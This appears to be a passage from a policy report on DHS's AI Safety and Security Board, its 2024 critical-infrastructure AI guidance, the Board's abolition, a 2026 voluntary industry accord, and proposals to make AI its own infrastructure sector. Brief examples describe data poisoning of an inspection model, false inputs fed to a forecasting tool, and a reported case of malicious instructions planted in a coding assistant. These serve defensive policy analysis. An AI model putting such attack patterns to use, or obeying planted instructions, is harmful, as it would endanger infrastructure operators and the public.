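Still, the fear was reasonable in April 2024, because the Board's recommendations might have ended up in the binding rules envisaged in the 2023 order. No such rules followed before Trump revoked the order. It is hard to tell whether the closed-model companies ever argued against open models inside the Board, because it had no duty to publish its minutes.

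### Who was missing

Meta was the most obvious absentee from the board. Chris McKay called it the leading provider of open AI models and found its exclusion "curious". He found it equally curious that the board left out Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and the AI company xAI. Thacker complained that nobody on the board represented open-source developers, although a large share of new AI tools would be built on their work.

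Mayorkas told FedScoop that he had deliberately left out social media companies because theirs was a "discrete line of endeavor" outside the Board's central concern. Social media isn't one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but Adobe, which is hardly infrastructure either, got a seat. Mayorkas's reason is good enough for excluding X, Musk's social network, but it's a poor reason for excluding Meta, which was a major AI developer as well as the owner of Facebook. An electricity company could run one of Meta's models on its own servers without using Facebook.

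Mayorkas also undercut his own reasoning for leaving out social media companies on the press call. When a reporter asked about the robocalls that had used an AI imitation of Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary that January, he replied that the incident showed why the Board was needed. He then discussed "shallow fakes", real videos and images slightly altered to change their message. Altered videos spread largely through social media, so he was justifying the Board with a problem that the excluded companies knew best.

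### Too narrow or too broad?

The Board was limited to infrastructure, which excluded some of its members' concerns. In her statement on joining, Wiley warned about bias and hate speech online, which advice on pipelines and power grids could do little to address. Mayorkas saw the limit as a strength. He said at the RSA Conference that the Board stood out because it dealt with practical uses of AI and with guidelines that would affect services people rely on.

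Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, thought the board's remit was far too broad. He wrote in a commentary for Federal News Network that the 16 sectors cover well over half of the US economy and include office buildings, cosmetics and casinos. He doubted that 22 people could advise on all of that, and wanted them to start with the grid, water, energy, planes, trains and hospitals.

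Mittelsteadt also wanted the Board to put cyber risk first. He argued that most of the dangers people attribute to AI are hypothetical, whereas software always has bugs and somebody always exploits them. At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft had found hackers using AI only for low-level jobs such as research, troubleshooting and writing phishing emails. He saw that as a chance to prepare before AI-assisted attacks became serious. The Board could look for gaps and overlaps in existing cyber rules, and ask whether agencies had enough staff. The small team that runs the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of software flaws, was already behind on its work.

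Mythos arrived within two years and showed that Mittelsteadt was right about cyber risk. DHS might have been better prepared if the board had spent 2024 on this problem, although CISA's staff cuts would have hurt either way.

Putting cyber risk first would have had a drawback, though, because much of what the civil rights members cared about had nothing to do with hackers. Wiley argued that infrastructure matters partly because it gives everyone equal access to goods and services. If a utility's AI system kept sending repair crews to one neighbourhood last, the service would be failing those residents even though nobody had attacked it, and a board looking only for intruders would probably miss the problem.

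Mittelsteadt's third request was that the Board also find out what was holding back useful AI. He cited a 2019 Google study in which machine learning predicted the output of wind turbines 36 hours ahead and made them about 20% more profitable.

### How DHS ended the Board

When Mayorkas presented the framework in November 2024, he told reporters he couldn't speak for the incoming Trump administration but hoped the Board "persists", according to FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board*. Trump's transition team had not yet arrived at the department.

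On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the 2023 order, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships on DHS's advisory committees with immediate effect. He tied the decision to "eliminating the misuse of resources" in a memo quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The Board's members had served just under nine months of their two-year terms.

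Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, protested the dismissals in a letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, on 29 January 2025. He accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss the old ones with no replacements ready. His attached list of affected committees includes the Board, but in the letter itself he argued mainly from other cases. He focused especially on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members while investigating Salt Typhoon, a hack of American telecoms companies.

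At that point the Board still formally existed but had no members. Noem abolished it and seven other bodies on 7 March 2025, after Trump's February order to reduce the federal bureaucracy. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists the Board by name. Oddly, the notice relies partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, from which Mayorkas had exempted the Board. It also cites the section of the Homeland Security Act under which he had created it.

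*Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) reports DHS's explanation that the eight committees had fulfilled their purpose. The Board had finished its framework, but Mayorkas had set the Board up to give quarterly advice on a fast-changing technology, so it's hard to see how its purpose could have been complete. Noem also closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where CISA and companies had worked together on cybersecurity. For a power company with no seat on the Board, losing the Council probably mattered more than losing the Board.

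### The September 2026 accord

The White House took a different approach on 29 September 2026, unveiling a voluntary accord in which six AI companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards of directors, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia had been represented on the Board, but the other two signatories, Meta and SpaceX, had not. Mayorkas had sought AI companies' advice on infrastructure run by others, whereas the accord contains promises about the companies' own models, and its signatories include no infrastructure operators or civil rights groups. On 3 December, the White House task force and the companies agreed that each company would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported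 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These commitments are firmer than anything required of Board members, but the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord is not binding and carries no legal penalty for missing the December deadline. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

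## The guidance for operators of critical infrastructure

DHS published two sets of advice on AI and critical infrastructure in 2024. It wrote the April guidelines for the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure, and the November framework also covered their suppliers, civil society and government. Most of the advice was sensible, but all of it was voluntary, and nobody had to tell DHS whether they followed it.

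Miller has no known byline on either document. Livesay (2024) covered the framework in *DHS releases AI safety framework focused on critical infrastructure* for Inside Cybersecurity, Miller's former employer.

### The April 2024 guidelines

CISA led the work on the April 2024 guidelines, and DHS released them on Monday 29 April, the first working day after the order's deadline. They run to 28 pages, according to SC Media, and sort the risks of AI into three kinds. Here they are as Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* describes them, with an invented example of each:

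- Attacks using AI. An attacker uses AI to plan or strengthen a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure. A criminal might have a language model write convincing emails to a gas company's engineers to steal their passwords.
- Attacks targeting AI systems. An attacker goes after the AI that an operator relies on. Someone might tamper with the training images for a system that looks for cracks in railway bridges, so that it misses them.
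- Failures in design and implementation. Nobody attacks, but the AI malfunctions because people planned, built or installed it badly. A hospital's staffing tool might schedule too few nurses in an epidemic because its developer trained it only on ordinary weeks.

The sector risk assessments mostly lacked estimates of likelihood, so DHS could describe the dangers but had little basis for ranking them. The assessments did show how operators were using AI, and CISA sorted those uses into ten categories, such as detecting events, forecasting and automating customer service. The most common uses involved predictive AI, but sector agencies reported less use of AI for tasks with more uncertain results, including forecasting and simulation.

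For dealing with the risks, DHS adapted the four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework:

1. Govern. Make safety and security a top business priority and decide who is responsible for them.
2. Map. Work out where the organisation uses AI and what could go wrong there. DHS encouraged operators to keep a careful inventory of their AI uses, according to Enterprise Security Tech, and to understand how they depend on AI vendors, according to OODA Loop's *CISA unveils guidelines for AI and critical infrastructure* (2024).
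3. Measure. Choose methods that staff can repeat to test AI systems and track their risks.
4. Manage. Put controls in place for the most important risks and maintain them. The sector agencies had suggested checking datasets and models, having people oversee automated processes, and planning how to respond to incidents.

Operators should repeat these steps for as long as they use a system. The advice is general because it had to suit both banks and dams, and DHS left operators to choose safeguards for their own circumstances. DHS also recognised that many operators would buy AI instead of building it, and could still bear some responsibility for running and maintaining it. But a buyer can't inspect everything inside a vendor's product, and guidelines for operators could do little about vendors' obligations to them.

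### The November 2024 framework

DHS released the framework on 14 November 2024, nine days after Trump won the election. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that DHS developed the text with the Board and that Mayorkas said industry was "intensely engaged" in the work. Livesay quotes the framework as proposing actions that organisations can "consider, adapt, and implement".

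It divides the work among five groups. The table combines summaries by three law firms, Baker McKenzie, Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster (2025).

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet hardware and software suppliers, secure buildings and access, protect customers' data, watch for unusual activity, report vulnerabilities |
| AI developers | Build in security from the start, test for bias and failures, control access to models, be open with customers, support independent assessments of higher-risk models |
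| Infrastructure owners and operators | Assess each use of AI, buy responsibly, keep people involved in consequential decisions, protect customer data, train staff, plan for AI incidents, tell the public how they use AI |
| Civil society (nonprofits, unions, academics) | Help write standards, do research, educate policymakers and the public |
| Public sector | Advance standards through law and regulation, fund research, respond to emergencies, avoid discriminatory uses of AI |

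DHS defined a developer as anyone who develops or trains AI models or applications or gives others access to them. A utility that trains its own model therefore has a developer's duties as well as an operator's.

In the AI supply chain, cloud providers are responsible for the computers and buildings, developers for the model that runs on them, and operators for the decisions they make with the model. DHS asked developers to tell operators enough for them to do their own risk assessments, and asked operators to track how the AI performs and share the results. It also asked cloud providers to agree with their customers on how to report suspicious activity.

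Some of the guidance doesn't clearly divide responsibilities. According to Alston & Bird, DHS asked cloud providers to scan their infrastructure for threats or "enable customers to scan" it. Unless the contract settles who scans, each side could assume the other is doing it. Other duties are hard to check. Developers are also asked to make sure their models "reflect human values and goals", but that standard is of little use to a power company judging whether a demand forecast is any good.

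The framework also ranks harm by scale. Its four levels run from damage to one operator's local service, through failures across one sector or several, to nationwide harm or serious help with making weapons.

### Illustration: a utility buys a forecasting tool

Suppose an electricity utility buys an AI tool that forecasts demand and runs on a cloud provider's servers. The utility uses each forecast to decide how much power to have ready the next day. DHS's advice was more general than this invented example.

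Under the April 2024 guidelines, the utility would start by making an executive responsible for the tool (govern). Staff would add it to an inventory, list the companies and data it depends on, and consider all three kinds of risk (map). A criminal could use AI to break into the utility's network. An intruder could feed the tool false weather data so that it predicts a mild evening. Or the tool could perform poorly during cold snaps because its training data included few of them.

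The utility would also test the forecasts against real demand, especially on unusual days (measure). If the tool predicts 1,000 megawatts for a freezing evening and customers need 1,150, the forecast has missed 13% of demand. The utility might decide that staff should return to their old forecasting method after an error this large (manage), which only works if somebody still knows how to use it.

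The November 2024 framework would also involve the tool's developer and the cloud provider. The developer would test the tool in ordinary and extreme conditions, tell the utility where it performs badly, and run a process for reporting and fixing flaws. The cloud provider would vet its own suppliers, keep the utility's data confidential, watch for intruders, and have a backup plan for outages. The utility would assess the tool before buying it, keep a person involved in decisions that could cut off power, and add AI failures to its emergency plans.

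If the forecast then failed on a freezing evening, the utility would share its performance data and the developer would look for the fault. The contract and existing law, not the framework, would determine who pays for the damage. A big utility can insist on seeing test results before it signs, while a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

The harm would also depend on how many utilities had bought the same tool. The failure might stay local if only one had, but if dozens had, the same flaw could disrupt forecasts across the sector on the same night. Somebody would have to compare inventories from different utilities to see that danger, and DHS didn't require operators to hand them over.

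### What happened to the plan for binding rules

The 2023 order gave agencies 240 days from the release of the April guidelines to take steps towards making at least parts of them binding. DHS released the guidelines on 29 April 2024, so the deadline fell on 25 December. The White House text applied this plan to the April guidelines, so it did not automatically extend to the November framework. For the utility in the example, a federal rule might also have needed action by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which Biden could only encourage to act.

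No binding version of the guidelines is known to have appeared before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, though agencies may have done preparatory work in private. Earlier that month, Morrison Foerster still described the federal approach to AI as "lighter-touch" and often reliant on collaborative guidelines.

Another of Trump's January orders, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required officials to identify actions under the 2023 order that conflicted with his AI policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The order did not automatically cancel the two documents, and it is unclear whether DHS has formally withdrawn either. Operators can still use them but don't have to report it, so it is hard to tell how many still do in 2026.

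Keeping the advice current is also a problem. Mayorkas told reporters that DHS intended the framework to be "a living document" that would change with the industry, according to Boak (2024) of the Associated Press. He has since left office, and the Board that helped write the framework no longer exists. Both documents also discuss attacks using AI, but they were written before Mythos, when models were not nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

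### Voluntary or binding?

One argument for voluntary guidance is that DHS could issue it quickly. The department produced both documents in little more than a year, and binding rules would probably have taken much longer. Another is that the sector agencies had little data, so rules written in 2024 could have forced operators to spend money on the wrong safeguards.

Voluntary guidance also made it easier to get industry's agreement. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive and a member of the Board, called the framework "a powerful tool" in a statement quoted in IBM's *DHS*. Mayorkas said that every Board member supported it and that he expected them to follow it and persuade others to do the same. Their support has some value, but a company could endorse the framework without changing anything.

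Supporters also hoped that the voluntary guidance would outlast Biden. Mayorkas said the framework "will endure". Baker McKenzie thought it was more likely to survive than the Board because industry had contributed so much to it, and Morrison Foerster thought companies might make it an industry standard without the government's help. Those predictions were reasonable, but companies and lawyers could keep citing the framework without making power stations any safer.

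The advice is voluntary, so an operator can ignore it without penalty. Government Technology quoted Mayorkas as saying the framework would go a long way towards protecting services "if widely adopted". The European Union chose binding law instead. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, classes AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk, and companies must meet requirements on risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight before selling them.

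Some evidence suggests that advice has not been enough. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) concluded after a year of research that few guardrails had emerged for AI's most acute risks. They compared the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They wrote that an AI failure at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, but one at a utility could leave people without power or water. They were judging safeguards in general, not these two documents, but they should have found more guardrails if DHS's advice were widely used.

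Binding rules would also have problems. According to a Mercatus Center paper, critical infrastructure policy is "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task", partly because almost anything can count as critical infrastructure. That is a good reason not to impose one set of AI rules on all 16 sectors, but a weaker objection to a narrow rule, such as requiring large utilities to keep a working backup for any AI system that helps run the grid.

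The Trump administration has kept to voluntary measures. Its June 2026 order encourages AI developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, and to give selected infrastructure operators limited early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline had suggested 90 days for the government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* describes the administration as preferring to govern AI through cybersecurity, infrastructure and procurement policy. Early access might help a power company fix its software before attackers get the same model, but it does little to make the company use AI carefully.

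The best argument for voluntary guidance was that nobody knew enough in 2024 to write good rules. The argument would be more convincing if DHS had used the time to find out which safeguards operators adopted and whether they worked. Even a simple reporting requirement would have helped.

### Making AI a sector of its own

In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed adding AI itself to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. ARI's paper *The Invisible Backbone*, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, calls on the president to do this through a national security memorandum. The new sector would include AI models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

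Kelly and Maksimov applied four tests that CISA had proposed for new sectors: the candidate must be a coherent group of assets or systems, disrupting it must do severe damage, existing arrangements must be inadequate, and designation must bring real benefits. They think AI passes all four, largely because so many services depend on a handful of models that one compromised model could harm many sectors at once. They cite a July 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant, in which someone slipped malicious instructions into an official version with 964,000 installations. The code failed to run only because of a syntax error.

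Space and the bioeconomy were earlier candidates for the list of critical infrastructure sectors, but Biden added neither when he renewed it in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Kelly and Maksimov reply that AI faces unusual threats, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and that no existing authority adequately covers its risks. They answer the objection to the bioeconomy well, but the objection to space less well, because AI is also spreading through every other sector.

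Designation would give AI a sector agency and make AI companies subject to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. ARI also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit data centres and help develop enforceable security standards. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) had proposed designating only AI data centres and giving CISA more money and staff.

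Johnson's (2026) CyberScoop article, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that Maksimov favours CISA as the lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and works across government. Matt Hayden, a former senior DHS official, told CyberScoop that he expected at least the most advanced models to be covered one day. But he predicted a turf war over who would lead, and thought an existing sector such as information technology might be enough. CISA's director can already add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a programme DHS introduced in July.

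Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. He worries that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) made a similar complaint in June when it announced a bill to make CISA update the sectors' security plans, some of which are more than a decade old.

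The sector system itself may not last. Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the agency was starting to focus on the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. The administration has also proposed moving core functions to the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. After its staff cuts, CISA could also do little with a new sector without more people to run it.

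For the utility in the illustration, designation would mostly affect its AI developer, which might have to report a serious cyber incident to the government. The utility might hear about the danger sooner, but it would still be free to skip testing its forecasts.
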